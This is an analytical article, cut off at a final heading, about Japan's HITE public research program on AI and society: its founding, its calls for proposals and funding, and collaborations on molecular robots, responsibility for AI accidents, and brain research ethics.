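# Japan's HITE research program: its aims and its idea of a human-information ecosystem

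## Why HITE was created and what it set out to do

The Human-Information Technology Ecosystem (HITE) was a Japanese public funding program for research on how people, institutions and information technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), should adapt to one another. It ran from April 2016 to March 2024 and supported 24 full research projects and ten small planning studies, at a direct cost of about 787 million yen. The grantees included philosophers, lawyers, economists, a physician and robotics researchers. HITE funded work on how AI might affect a society and how that society and its engineers could respond, rather than work on building better AI.

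The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a national agency, funded the program. JST (2026) describes its work as ranging from basic research and support for start-ups to an investment fund for universities. One of its centers, the Research Institute of Science and Technology for Society (RISTEX), managed the program. JST's *The Establishment of RISTEX* traces the center to a world science conference in Budapest in 1999, where the delegates added "science in society and science for society" to the older aim of producing knowledge. A forerunner opened in 2001, RISTEX took its present form in 2005, and from 2006 it funded other people's research.

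RISTEX funds "social technology" (*shakai gijutsu*). According to the center's definition, which *社会的問題の顕在性と潜在性が研究成果に与える影響* (茅 and 奥和田, 2015) quotes from a pamphlet, this is technology that joins the natural sciences with the humanities and social sciences to build new social systems, and that tackles problems society has now or can expect later. In 2016 most RISTEX programs dealt with existing problems. HITE belonged to a smaller group of programs, which RISTEX labels "socialization of technology", that study the trouble a new technology may bring as it enters society. Such a program has to find the people a technology will affect, who often don't know they will be affected, whereas people with an existing problem usually know they have it and can join in.

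Jiro Kokuryo (國領 二郎), a professor of policy management at Keio University, supervised HITE throughout. He had begun his career at Japan's public telephone company. Hideaki Shiroyama of the University of Tokyo's graduate schools for law and politics became his deputy in January 2017. Their advisers included an economist, a philosopher, an AI researcher and a director of a consumers' association. RISTEX planned a six-year program and later extended it to eight years to allow time for a round of joint Japanese-British projects.

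### The preparatory study

RISTEX started planning the program in January 2015, during what Japanese writers call the third AI boom. Deep learning, in which software learns for itself which features of the data matter, had begun to give practical results. The fullest account of these months is 國領 (2023), *「人と情報のエコシステム」研究開発領域 事後評価用資料*, an insider's report that Kokuryo submitted to the program's final evaluators. Kokuryo names two publications that shaped the discussion. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at risk from computers. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted in a 2005 book that machines would pass human intelligence in 2045, the moment known as the singularity. The Japanese media took up such claims eagerly, and the journal of the Information Processing Society of Japan opened 2015 with a feature on whether the singularity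 was 30 years off.

The study consisted of a literature review, interviews, three workshops between June 2015 and January 2016, and a public forum in February 2016. For the literature review, *人工知能やロボットの社会的影響に関する先行的研究動向* (西下, 茅 and colleagues, 2015) covered Europe and America and found efforts already under way there to consider the social effects of AI and robots early, with experts from many fields. The workshops refined the topic and narrowed the list of people who might run the program. Many of the eventual advisers had attended them.

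RISTEX counted 72 interviewees. JST's *人と情報のエコシステム* (2016), a set of slides for that year's conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, describes how they were asked to draw their view of a society full of AI. Each drew freehand on a chart with one axis from small change to large and the other from pessimism to optimism. The slide reproduces 33 of the answers, which differ. They came from AI researchers, a philosopher, a macroeconomist, a professional board-game player and others. The slide's breakdown of interviewees lists 27 scholars from the humanities and social sciences, 19 information scientists and 22 people from companies and elsewhere, a total of 68. JST does not account for the other four. A larger survey also found experts divided. JST's *平成28年度 戦略的創造研究推進事業（社会技術研究開発） 提案募集のご案内* (2016), the guide for applicants to the first call, cites a Pew Research Center study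 in which 1,896 experts split almost evenly, 48 percent pessimistic and 52 percent optimistic, about robots taking jobs.

RISTEX concluded from the interviews that nobody could yet state the benefits and risks of these technologies clearly, because people still discussed them through rival interpretations, images and metaphors. Expert assessment would therefore not be enough, and researchers would have to gather the subjective views of many kinds of people early in development just to find out what the problems might be.

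The evidence supports the first half of this claim better than the second. The disagreement among the seventy-odd interviewees is a good reason to doubt that any one of them could write the list of problems. But they were all experts, so their disagreement cannot show that lay people would see what they missed. The case for wider participation must rest on something else, presumably that people who live with a technology know things about their own lives that its designers do not.

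RISTEX heard a similar complaint at its own forum. The speakers were a translator and critic, a robotics professor, a lawyer, a hospital's deputy director and a philosopher. One audience member found it jarring that researchers and engineers did most of the talking while users were absent. Another asked who the "people" in the program's title were, and suggested starting from patients with intractable diseases or the elderly. A third wanted guidance for companies, such as a fixed share of profits to spend on ethical and social questions.

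### The gap HITE claimed to fill

By 2016 many Japanese officials were already discussing AI and society. In September 2015 a council of the education ministry had asked for interdisciplinary research on the ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI) that a technology raises. So RISTEX had to explain why another body was necessary.

JST's *平成30年度 戦略的創造研究推進事業（社会技術研究開発） 提案募集のご案内* (2018), the guide to HITE's third call for proposals, names four bodies abroad: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Future of Life Institute, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and the Partnership on AI, whose members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft. These bodies were quite different from one another. According to the Cabinet Office's *国外の検討動向*, a list of foreign initiatives, the Oxford institute studied the future that technology would bring, especially crises, while the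 Partnership was an alliance of companies that wanted to examine AI's social effects and inform the public accurately. The Future of Life Institute was probably the closest to a model for HITE, as it had used a 10-million-dollar gift from Elon Musk to fund 37 projects in computer science, law and ethics, economics, education and policy.

The 2018 guide points to two Japanese groups, a Cabinet Office panel on AI and human society and an internal affairs ministry conference on networked AI, which listed issues and drafted principles for developers. RISTEX argued that Japan still lacked continuing occasions for such work, methods for doing it and people trained to do it. Kokuryo wrote in his final report that councils deliberate, but somebody else has to do the sustained research that backs up their conclusions. He added that a research institute of the economy ministry was studying only economic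 effects, and that a center at RIKEN, a national research institute, had a permanent team on AI in society inside an AI laboratory. He said no one in Japan was trying to run ethical, legal and social research alongside technical development and feed the results back to both engineers and the public.

This comparison is RISTEX's own, and it had softened its claim slightly by 2018. In the 2016 guide, it complained of too few occasions and venues for such work. In the 2018 guide, by which time the government panels existed, it complained of too few *continuing* ones. The institutions also shared people. Shiroyama sat on the internal affairs ministry's conference, Kokuryo presented HITE to the Cabinet Office panel in July 2016, and researchers from the RIKEN team later won HITE grants. It seems fairer to describe HITE as the research arm the councils lacked than as their rival.

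### People and technology as one ecosystem

Kokuryo explained the reasoning behind the program in his message to the first applicants, starting with privacy. Few people gave privacy much weight in the Internet's early years, and it grew into a serious problem. He argued that most problems of this kind would have been easier to solve if developers had recognized them early and built in a remedy, so engineers need to hear from society at the start. He also argued that people who know little about a technology may reject it on a vague feeling, and that engineers who meet this reaction come to see all public feedback as an obstacle. The two sides then stop talking, and development continues without feedback until, after a great deal of money and labor, somebody halts or restricts the product on ethical grounds.

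Kokuryo's approach assumes that people and technology both keep changing as they act on each other. A funder can therefore try to influence both, by giving developers early feedback and by helping the public understand what a technology does and how to use it safely. The 2018 guide lists children, policymakers and company managers among the people to reach. Kokuryo expected the two efforts together to speed up technological progress, so he was not proposing HITE as a restraint on AI.

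Nobody can give early feedback on an effect that nobody foresees. Kokuryo conceded much of this. He wrote that problems take many forms, that technologies combine in unexpected ways (he mentioned AI and networked devices), and that plans for a technology often fail to achieve their goals. He concluded that engineers and society must never stop talking, so that both can adjust as things change. That is a reasonable reply, but the privacy example is still weaker than it looks, because privacy is easy to pick out in hindsight. At the time, someone would have had to choose it from a long list of possible worries and then pay for the remedy. Dominique Chen, an entrepreneur and researcher on one of the first projects, touched on who would pay in a conversation printed in JST's *Human-Information Technology Ecosystem Vol.01*. He said that companies pursuing short-term profit have no incentive to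 consider what technology means to people in the long run, and he saw that as a reason for academic programs like HITE.

In his English message in the same booklet, Kokuryo explains the program's name. He wanted to go beyond human-focused design to "an ecosystem in which technology and people coevolve while interacting". Arina Tsukada, an editor who worked on HITE's publications, had proposed the name. The biological comparison is loose. JST's slides explain "ecosystem" both as a cycle of living things, such as a food chain, and as mutual help and shared prosperity, and only the second meaning implies that all sides benefit. The program's texts use "co-evolution" more precisely, to mean that technology and social institutions change in response to each other. Kokuryo described it as a step beyond the socialization of technology, a phrase that can suggest society must get used to a finished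 product.

The Japanese word for the state that co-evolution should lead to is *najimi*. In everyday speech it means a comfortable fit that comes with familiarity, as when a new shoe gradually takes the shape of the foot. English has no good equivalent. JST wrote of a society in which information technology and human beings "go hand-in-hand", and its *About HITE R&D Focus Area* uses "a harmonious relationship", but neither phrase conveys that the fit takes time and use.

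The 2016 and 2018 guides both cite, as a technical source, a 1998 textbook on information systems by 浦昭二 (Ura) and co-authors. The textbook defines an information system as the way an organization or a society collects, processes, transmits and uses the information its activities require. In the broad sense, the system includes both human and mechanical parts; in the narrow sense, it is only the computer-centered part, which must still have *najimi* (roughly, a good fit) with the activities of the organization around it. A payroll program that computes every salary correctly would fail this test if no clerk could fit it into the working month. HITE extended the definition from a single organization to society at large, and it expected some of the adapting to come from people and rules, whereas the textbook requires the system to adapt.

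At the outset, RISTEX asked applicants to define for themselves what *najimi* between a society and its technology would look like. It reasoned that norms, laws and values were themselves open to revision, and that a ready-made ideal would determine in advance what counted as a problem. The program adopted its own definition only in 2023. Leaving the term open suited the theory, but it also meant that HITE began with no standard for measuring progress toward its central aim.

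### The official goals of April 2016

The education and science ministry fixed HITE's goals in a notice of 11 April 2016, and the program opened on 28 April. The overall aim was a society in which information technology and people have reached *najimi*. The work towards it falls into four steps:

1. Grasp and foresee the changes, good and bad, that information technology may bring, put them on the public agenda and devise responses.
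2. Examine values, ethical views and existing institutions in the light of those changes, and offer a range of options for the direction to take.
3. Feed the results back into technology and rules. The notice treats finding problems, weighing values and making proposals as a cycle, and asks for research on how to establish it.
4. Build a lasting platform, meaning the places and mechanisms that keep the cycle going.

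The ministry and RISTEX set these goals before HITE made any grants, so the goals are good evidence of what the program's founders intended but cannot show what they achieved.

Suppose, for example, that a company is developing software to rank job applicants. In the first step, researchers meet the developers, some employers and some job seekers while the product is still a prototype. They note and publish that the software could ensure every application is read, but could also learn old prejudices from past hiring decisions. In the second step, the group examines what people mean by a fair choice and whether employment law assumes that a human makes it. The group then sets out options, including a right to an explanation, regular audits, and a ban on ranking in the final round. In the third step, the developers change the software so that it records the reasons for its rankings, the labor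 ministry revises its guidance, and schools teach applicants how to contest a result. When the next version appears, the same network of people, which is the platform, examines it using the methods and vocabulary they already have.

The 2016 guide defines a platform, in words from one of Kokuryo's books, as the tools and mechanisms that underlie communication and help different parties work together. The platform should keep pace with the technology and serve developers as a steering wheel rather than an excessive brake. RISTEX made the platform HITE's output, while the society with *najimi* was to come about through work that others did after the program had closed. By that reasoning, HITE could be faulted for failing to leave behind a working platform, but not for failing to reach *najimi* by its closing date.

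## How the calls for proposals changed from 2016 to 2019

RISTEX chose its grantees through four annual calls for proposals. Teams could apply for a full project or, in the first two years, a planning study. Planning studies paid up to three million yen for six months' work on a promising idea that was not yet ready for a full project. Kokuryo gives the numbers of applications and awards in his final report, and the success rates can be calculated from them.

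| Call | Project applications | Projects funded | Success rate | Planning studies: applications | Planning studies: funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 54 | 5 | 9.3% | 13 | 6 |
| 2017 | 55 | 6 | 10.9% | 11 | 4 |
| 2018 | 50 | 7 | 14.0% | – | – |
| 2019 (with the UK) | 31 | 6 | 19.4% | – | – |
| Total | 190 | 24 | 12.6% | 24 | 10 |

The success rate doubled in three years, while RISTEX made five to seven awards each time. The number of applicants fell most in 2019, when every team needed a British partner, so the higher rate doesn't mean that HITE became easier to get into. The averages also don't show the advantage held by teams that RISTEX already knew. Five of the six winners in 2017 had applied the year before. Three had held planning studies, and the other two had revised proposals that RISTEX had turned down.

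### A vague first call

For the first call, JST offered six themes: the co-evolution platform itself, law and institutions, ethics and philosophy, the economy and employment, education, and human-centered technology development. Applicants could pick two. According to Kokuryo's December 2018 mid-term report to HITE's evaluators, applicants chose the platform for 50 of the 67 proposals (including planning studies), technology development for 29, education for eight, and law for only five.

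Many of these proposals aimed to solve existing problems with information technology, but HITE wanted research into the new problems the technology might cause. For example, a proposal for a camera system to detect falls in a nursing home would not have fit the program. A study of when staff would trust such a system too much or too little would have, and HITE later funded a project of this sort. Reviewers stopped considering proposals that added nothing to the platform. Some of the advisers also confused the two kinds of research until Kokuryo explained the difference during the selection meetings.

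The 2016 guide gave applicants some reason to propose problem-solving projects. JST opened it by describing RISTEX as a center that solves concrete social problems, and ruled out only two kinds of research: work on AI, robots or connected devices as such, and work without cooperation between the natural sciences, the humanities and social sciences, and the people affected. A problem-solving project could avoid both exclusions. In his message to the next year's applicants, printed in JST's *平成29年度 戦略的創造研究推進事業（社会技術研究開発） 提案募集のご案内* (2017), Kokuryo acknowledged that the vagueness of the first call had led to the rejection of some excellent proposals, and that the abstract phrase "co-evolution platform" had left it unclear what HITE was meant to leave behind.

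### Narrower calls in 2017 and 2018

Kokuryo responded by narrowing the subject. From 2017, HITE dealt with the social issues that arise as machines, including pure software, increasingly learn, judge and even reproduce themselves without direct intervention by their makers. People then have to rethink the human role in systems made up of humans and machines. Kokuryo left open whether such machines are autonomous. Applicants could ask what autonomy is, and could argue either way on whether a machine can have any autonomy apart from its maker's intentions.

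He also replaced the six themes with five outputs that the program as a whole should produce. In the 2018 guide JST lists them as follows:

1. Methods for feeding society's demands back into the development of information technology.
2. Methods for improving literacy, meaning both the public's understanding of technology and the developers' understanding of society.
3. Mechanisms that let policymakers and designers of business models adapt rules and management to technical progress.
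4. A platform for dialogue between technology and society.
5. Concepts that can serve as a common basis for that dialogue.

Kokuryo gave responsibility as an example of a missing concept. Engineers and lawyers cannot discuss who should answer for damage done by an AI system until they agree on what responsibility means and what a machine would need to contain for anyone to assign responsibility.

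JST ruled out three kinds of research, in the same words in 2017 and 2018:

- research on AI, robots, connected devices and similar technology as such;
- research that uses information technology to solve society's problems;
- research on information technology in general, where the technology does not learn, judge or reproduce itself autonomously.

The ban on problem-solving research directly addressed the confusion of 2016, and Kokuryo reports that more of the later applicants understood what HITE was for. The restriction to autonomous technology is harder to reconcile with his reasoning. His main example of a problem that developers should have caught early was privacy on the Internet, but the Internet of the 1990s involved little technology that could learn or make judgments. HITE does not seem to have applied the restriction strictly. In 2018 it funded two projects on managing personal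 data, which was topical because the EU's data protection regulation had just come into force.

The calls also served to fill gaps. In 2017 Kokuryo said that proposals on employment and the economy, on literacy, on religious perspectives and on building a community of researchers would have a slight advantage. RISTEX funded two planning studies on AI and work, one of which grew into a full project, but it found no project that year whose main output was a community for dialogue. Only 11 percent of the proposals were in that category.

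The third call was supposed to be the last, so in 2018 RISTEX offered no planning studies and Kokuryo pressed harder for the missing work on law and economics, on safety, and on training for developers, users and policymakers. He called the research community HITE's greatest concern and suggested that a team might found a magazine. JST also changed the fourth output from a "community" of people who take part in dialogue, as it had been in 2017, to a "platform" for dialogue. This time the category drew more proposals than any other. The winning team included Arina Tsukada, who was already producing HITE's booklets, and Kokuryo describes the project as an offshoot of the program's own activities. RISTEX staff had also approached researchers directly about themes that nobody had covered. The call therefore produced the missing project, but it is weak evidence that a wider community was waiting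 to take part.

### The joint call with Britain

In September 2018 RISTEX and Britain's Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) held a workshop for seven researchers from the UK and ten from Japan to look for topics that the two funders could support jointly. The Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) joined them for the call, which JST announced on 8 May 2019. Reviewers in Japan interviewed 29 of the 31 teams. A joint board of four assessors and a chair from each country then met in London and chose six teams. Kokuryo and Shiroyama were two of the Japanese assessors. JST gave each winner between 22.7 and 25.3 million yen in direct costs, a much narrower range than the 15.9 to 67 million that earlier projects had received.

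The call had a new theme, the differences between Western modernism and Japanese tradition. In the notice to researchers, JST (2019) wrote that HITE's work so far had revealed such differences over the autonomy of human behavior and the relationship between people and machines. It hoped that joint projects would compare the two and build "mutually-acceptable governance mechanisms". The English version also describes the call more broadly, as being about AI's impact on society, and a team could presumably win without comparing traditions. Three of the six winning titles mention a comparison of cultures or of the two countries.

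### From socialization to co-evolution

The ministry's notice of April 2016 already mentions co-evolution, and so does Kokuryo's message to the first applicants, in which he denied that either technology or society simply determines the other. Kokuryo calls co-evolution a step beyond the socialization of technology, which implies that HITE moved from one idea to the other during the program, but the calls show no such change. If the program's founders ever held the simpler view, they had given it up before they asked for proposals.

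Kokuryo's view of how to run such a program did develop. RISTEX usually worked in sequence: its staff defined a problem, researchers built a prototype solution, and a further grant paid for putting the solution into use. In the mid-term report, Kokuryo argued that this order fails for a fast-moving technology, because the problems planners imagine at the start soon go out of date and because finding the problem is itself part of the research. He compared the alternative to agile software development, in which programmers work in short cycles and revise the specification as they learn. He asked RISTEX to recognize "problem exploration plus co-evolution" as a second type of program with its own evaluation forms, since the existing forms were written for programs with fixed goals.

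He has a point about the forms. But a program that may redefine its goals along the way can hardly fail, and outsiders need something fixed to judge it by. The five outputs, which HITE had from its second year, came closest to that.

### How far people can control AI

Kokuryo also reports a change in thinking about control. In the 2016 guide, the diagram of HITE's logic included keywords meant to suggest *najimi*, such as "humans control", "human-centered" and "choose". From 2017 the keywords were "mindfulness", "ethical", "public-interest capitalism", "techno-animism" (roughly, seeing something like a spirit in machines) and "RRI" (responsible research and innovation, a European policy of involving the public early). Kokuryo takes the older list as proof that the founders thought people could control AI and design it around human beings. He adds that members of several projects then pointed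 out that learning systems such as deep learning keep developing, and that people cannot control them completely.

The change of view is clear in Kokuryo's report of December 2018, but the calls show it only in the keywords and in the open question about machine autonomy. In 2016 Kokuryo had already warned the first applicants that technology might run out of control. He made "emergence", the unpredictable results of many parties acting on one another, one of the program's two key terms, along with "protocol", the shared words and manners that a dialogue needs. In both 2017 and 2018 JST still asked for methods of building the public's judgments into the "human-centered design" of information technology. The first projects started in November 2016, which left them little time to influence the new keywords that came out the following April. Kokuryo does not say which projects raised the objection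 or when.

One weakness of the argument is Kokuryo's claim, in his final report, that learning AI goes on developing after it has left its developers' hands. This is true of some systems, such as a recommendation service that adjusts itself to every click, but many others are released with their internal parameters frozen and learn nothing lasting from users until their developers train them again. A frozen model can still surprise people, because users give it material and tools that its developers never tried. The better reason for doubting full control is that nobody can test a complex model in every situation or follow exactly how it reaches an answer. Kokuryo comes nearer to this in his foreword to JST's *人とAIが共進化する未来へ*, the second HITE booklet, where he says it is reasonable to worry that AI will make decisions more opaque and so escape human control. He also points out there that people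 already leave many decisions to automatic systems, and that there may be rather few problems peculiar to AI.

Incomplete control is also a weak reason to give up on human-centered design. Trainers design a guide dog's training entirely around the needs of a blind person, even though the owner does not control the dog's every movement and the dog goes on learning after its training ends. The owner can still correct the dog or stop it. Similarly, a company can limit what an AI system has access to, test it, keep records of what it does and withdraw it. Human-centered design concerns whose needs come first, so it does not require complete control. The lack of complete control is a good reason to watch systems after their release and to settle in advance who answers for the harm they do. This conclusion fits Kokuryo's older advice that engineers and society should never stop talking.

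### Western and Japanese ideas of autonomy

The doubts about control led to the theme of the British call. In a discussion that RISTEX arranged among three projects on responsibility, the researchers criticized modern criminal law for assuming a person of free will who controls objects without being influenced by the surroundings, an idea they traced to modern Western philosophy. In the 2018 briefing for applicants, *人と情報のエコシステム（HITE）* (國領, 2018), Kokuryo listed human autonomy as an emerging issue, separate from familiar worries such as inequality and surveillance. He went further in a talk to JST staff that November, arguing that information technology fits poorly with Western institutions that presuppose the modern individual, while China's centralized system suits data very well. He concluded that humanity needs to look for a new "cyber civilization".

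On its English page, JST widens the contrast from Japan to Asia, which it credits with a tradition of viewing people "not at the center but as a part of the cosmos". The idea may well help people think about machines that are neither tools nor persons, but as a description of two cultures it needs more support than HITE had in 2019. The evidence came from discussions within a Japanese program, before any of the joint projects had started. Western philosophers have argued for centuries about whether anyone is a self-governing individual, and a Japanese government council was drafting principles for a "human-centered" AI society while HITE was reconsidering the phrase. Comparative research was a sensible way to test the claim, but the notice to applicants presented the difference as something HITE had already found.

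### An undefined *najimi*, and its translations

RISTEX left *najimi* undefined in all four calls so that norms would stay open to revision. Kokuryo gave privacy as an example, because how much disclosure people accept depends on the service, their generation and their values. He conceded that opinions might differ about leaving the term undefined.

In 2016, reviewers judged proposals partly on how they defined *najimi*. Applicants had to present a clear and suitable vision of a society with *najimi* and explain who would use their results to bring it about. To judge whether a vision was suitable, reviewers needed some idea of their own of what *najimi* is, and the keywords in the diagram gave applicants a fair hint of what RISTEX had in mind. By 2017, the published selection criteria no longer included the vision. Applicants instead had to show a clear contribution to the five outputs and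 name a group of people who would receive the results. Teams still had to consider what *najimi* might be, and RISTEX asked them about it again when their projects ended.

The English translations made "najimi" even vaguer. JST's "hand-in-hand" suggests that the two partners are already in step, and its "harmonious relationship" leaves little room for the complaints that HITE wanted people to voice early. The notice for the British call says that technologies "will be familiar with people's lives", which reverses who is becoming familiar with whom. "Familiar" does imply time and habit, but it leaves out fit, because people can grow familiar with things that suit them badly. One of the 2017 projects avoided the problem by leaving the word untranslated and calling its subject "NAJIMI society".

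## How humanities scholars and engineers worked together

HITE spent 787.5 million yen in direct costs. The 24 projects received 761.5 million of this, an average of about 31.7 million each, and the ten planning studies received the other 26 million. Most projects lasted between three and four years, so a typical team had roughly nine million yen a year. That is modest for an engineering group, so HITE could not rely on money to influence a laboratory's plans and had to interest the engineers in the work.

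### How the management team brought people together

Kokuryo met each team as soon as HITE had selected it. He says he told the researchers that papers and conference talks were not the final goal, and that he wanted them to put issues on the public agenda, propose policies and influence how engineers develop technology. Each of the 18 projects from the first three calls then got two or three advisers, who attended its workshops and events. Until the pandemic, all the teams also met at a yearly retreat. During panel discussions there, the audience typed questions into the messaging program Slack, and any specialist in the room could answer.

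RISTEX used the planning studies partly to bring teams together. A team with a good idea but the wrong mix of people could get a small grant and an introduction to another team. Five of the ten planning studies became full projects.

The most unusual tool was a magazine edited by Arina Tsukada. Kokuryo thought researchers felt little curiosity about official goals such as contributing to "Society 5.0", the government's name for a future society built on data. An editor could put such goals into more interesting words and bring researchers from different projects together for three-way interviews. Kokuryo reports that projects cooperated more after these interviews.

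In a January 2017 example from the first issue of JST's *Human-Information Technology Ecosystem*, Dominique Chen explained that his project was looking for an idea of well-being suited to Japan, because Western research starts from an individual's positive feelings. Arisa Ema, who studies science and society, doubted that values begin with individuals, since values form among people, goods and institutions. Toru Nishigaki, a HITE adviser who had worked on mainframe computers before turning to philosophy, wanted HITE to recruit engineers from real development projects, but admitted that they have little time to think about social effects. Chen and Nishigaki had both moved between engineering and the humanities long before HITE. Engineers who had not were harder to involve, and four collaborations show how HITE approached this.

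Participants wrote nearly all the accounts of these collaborations. The accounts describe what the teams tried, but they cannot show what would have happened without HITE, because nobody followed a comparable group of engineers outside the program.

### Molecular robots

A molecular robot is a device made of DNA and other biological molecules that senses its surroundings, processes the information and acts on the result. Akihiko Konagaya (小長谷 明彦), then at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, led a group of engineers and scientists in this field. They hoped to use the robots in medicine, for instance as artificial pancreatic cells. The obvious dangers were that someone might turn the robots into weapons, or that the robots might harm a patient from inside the body. Konagaya had seen researchers at an American conference study such risks while the technology was still in development. He had looked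 for Japanese scholars to do the same with him and found none.

Ryuma Shineha, then at Seijo University, led a group of scholars of science and society who had worked on genetically modified crops and nanotechnology but knew few information researchers. The two groups applied separately in 2016. RISTEX gave each a planning study and arranged a meeting, and Shineha's group chose molecular robots as the technology it would assess. Both groups then won full projects, which ran from October 2017 to March 2021 and together cost 55.9 million yen. In 2018 the groups wrote a joint review of molecular robotics and its ethical questions, which Shineha, Tanaka and colleagues (2020) republished as *分子ロボティクス研究の現状とＥＬＳＩに関する検討*.

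Konagaya planned three layers of rules: general principles, guidelines for basic research and guidelines for drug research. His final report to RISTEX, *分子ロボット ELSI 研究とリアルタイム技術アセスメント研究の共創*, explains why this went slowly. Naoto Kawahara of Kyushu University's hospital led the drafting of the principles, after studying medical ethics, an American engineers' code and the principles of synthetic biology. When the group presented the draft in March 2018, the molecular robotics researchers could not agree on who should issue it, or in what capacity. They spent another year on it, brought in younger colleagues and published version 1.2 in March 2019.

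The researchers did not finish the guidelines for basic research. Konagaya blames the pandemic, which stopped the workshops, but he also found that a research community needs much longer to agree on rules than he had planned. Kokuryo later credited the collaboration with "development guidelines", which overstates the result, because the researchers had completed only the first of the three layers.

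Konagaya believes the dispute over who should issue the principles was useful in itself, because it made the researchers think about governing themselves. A weakness of self-government is that the rules would restrict the people who write them. The group heard from few outsiders, and only late. In August 2020 it held two online discussions about using molecular robots in agriculture, one with six farmers and one with five members of the public.

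Three of his other observations could help anyone who tries this elsewhere:

- Engineers accepted "responsible research and innovation" more readily than ELSI. To them ELSI looked like a mold that outsiders wanted to press onto their work, while the other phrase appealed to their own values.
- Regular contact mattered more than software. Shineha's group had planned an online system for assessing the technology as it developed, but it was not ready in 2017 and the two groups made do with a web forum. Konagaya felt that real cooperation came in 2020, when they met online for half an hour nearly every week.
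- Money worked on students. The project paid for trips to an international contest in the United States if a Japanese team wrote about the ethical issues of its own design. In 2018 most teams did so superficially. By 2019, in Konagaya's judgment, every team went deep. He cheerfully compared the method to luring people with candy, and did not know whether students would carry on without it.

Konagaya and his partners organized 15 workshops and symposia, mostly alongside the engineers' own meetings. He says a talk on ethics no longer seemed out of place there, but few researchers had begun to apply ethics in their own work. He also wrote that he was not sure co-evolution needs a special platform, although HITE wanted to leave one as its legacy.

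The collaboration continued after the HITE grants ended. *分子ロボット技術の社会実装に関する RRI コミュニケーション実践の企画調査*, JST's report on a later planning study under another RISTEX program, calls Konagaya's project the study's forerunner and describes further online talks with people in Hokkaido, where farmers had already been through a dispute over modified crops. Ken Komiya, a member of Konagaya's team, then led a full project on self-governance from October 2021 to March 2025, which he reported on in *研究者の自治に基づく分子ロボット技術のＲＲＩ実践モデルの構築*. This is the best evidence that the pairing worked, since the researchers chose to continue without HITE's money. Konagaya's own search for partners had failed, so it is also plausible that they would not have met so soon on their own.

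### Responsibility for accidents caused by AI

Three projects from the 2017 call examined who should be held responsible for an accident caused by an AI system. Takako Yoshida of the Tokyo Institute of Technology studied people's sense of control when they work with a partly automatic system, in a project that JST lists in English as "Which controls which?". Minoru Asada, an engineering professor at Osaka University, led a project on whether the law could treat an AI system as a kind of person. Kazuya Matsuura, a philosopher at Toyo University, worked on the concept of responsibility. The three projects received a total of 107.9 million yen. Just after the projects were selected, RISTEX brought the three researchers together for the magazine interview in which they criticized criminal law's assumption of free will.

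Cars with "level 3" automation show why humanities scholars and engineers needed each other. Such a car drives itself under set conditions, but the human must take over when the car requests it. Suppose the request comes two seconds before a crash. A psychologist can test whether a driver who has been idle for an hour can regain control in that time. A lawyer can explain what negligence requires, and a philosopher can ask whether it makes sense to blame someone who was in charge only in name.

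RISTEX thought this work could lead to a policy proposal. On 19 November 2018 it held a meeting on automated driving and criminal liability with a Nagoya University team from a JST program for joint research with industry. About 80 people came, including JST's president, lawyers and government officials. The head of a research institute on standards for automated driving described the state of level 3 cars and level 2 cars, in which the driver must supervise throughout. RISTEX offered long-term proposals.

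According to Kokuryo, his side learned where national policy stood and got a sense of whether its own ideas were reasonable. He does not mention any official taking up one of those ideas. The three projects had agreed on what was wrong with the existing concept of responsibility, though agreeing on a replacement is harder.

### Brain research and AI

ERATO is a JST scheme that gives a leading scientist a large grant for basic research. In 2018 Yuji Ikegaya, a professor of pharmaceutical sciences at the University of Tokyo, started an ERATO project to combine brains with AI. His team planned to implant chips in rats so that the animals could sense things they normally cannot, to decode hidden information in the brain, to connect brains to the internet, and to link several brains together. ERATO's reviewers wanted more attention to the ethics. In July 2019 the JST department in charge asked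 RISTEX for help.

HITE's management team worried that the public might conclude that ethics was now HITE's job and no longer Ikegaya's, or might see the exercise as a way to shield the scientists from criticism. The two sides therefore agreed on ground rules before they began. Each would stay independent, they would split the costs, and the aim would be for the brain researchers to think about the ethics of their own work. There would be two phases, with a decision after the first on whether to continue.

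The rules also listed raising social acceptance of the technology as a purpose. This is hard to reconcile with the worry about a shield, because a group that hopes the public will accept a technology cannot easily conclude that the public should reject it.

In the first phase, from December 2020 to April 2021, the two sides met four times to explain their fields to each other and discuss the unease between researchers and society. The second phase ran from July 2021 to March 2023, with nine regular meetings, seven study sessions, a survey and two online workshops with members of the public. The collaboration also produced a joint statement on ethical problems, a booklet and videos in which the scientists talk about their doubts. Ikegaya's side said it had gained a new view of its project and some public trust. Kokuryo does not report that the scientists changed or dropped any experiment as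 a result.

Shineha, Ishida and colleagues (2022) reported the survey in *脳神経科学・脳情報の利用に関する意識調査*. In July 2022 they questioned 2,000 members of a commercial online panel, with equal numbers in five age groups. They also questioned 108 volunteers who work or study in neuroscience, recruited through academic societies and a research center. About 64 percent of the public approved of promoting neuroscience, and about the same share approved of using information from people's brains. Only 3 to 4 percent opposed either one, and the rest were undecided. Yet 70 percent said they knew little or nothing about neuroscience, so much of this approval must be tentative. Approval also depended on the use. About 79 percent thought medical uses would be acceptable, while 30 percent thought selling brain data would be unacceptable and 43 percent could not say.

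The public and the experts differed over what makes the technology acceptable, and even more over how well people can judge what they hear about neuroscience:

| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to know (public) or explain (experts) how the brain works | 57.3% | 75.9% |
| Wants to know or explain the possible medical uses | 53.6% | 70.4% |
| Acceptance depends on how serious the risks and accidents could be | 33.4% | 19.4% |
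| Acceptance depends on scientific validity | 21.7% | 51.9% |
| Acceptance depends on whether society needs the technology | 22.6% | 38.0% |
| Doubts that people can pick out sound information on neuroscience | 28.1% | 73.1% |

Some of these gaps are smaller than they look, because respondents could tick several items. When asked what they wanted to know or explain, the experts ticked 4.4 items on average and the public 3.0, which raises almost every expert figure. The difference over risk is more convincing, because the experts chose it less often even though they ticked slightly more items on that question too. Both groups wanted ethical guidelines to cover data management and privacy. The experts gave more weight than the public to stigma, meaning discrimination based on what a person's brain data reveal.

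In its press release, JST (2022) described the researchers as "ahead of the curve" on issues such as stigma and fair access. That may be true of stigma, but it is an odd summary of a survey in which the public worried more about accidents. The survey partly supports HITE's founding claim that experts alone cannot identify the problems of a technology, because lay people clearly ranked the issues differently. However, they chose from lists that researchers had written, so the survey could not reveal a problem the researchers had missed. The public workshops had a better chance of doing that, but HITE kept its map of their results for internal use.

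### Avatars and the meaning of productivity

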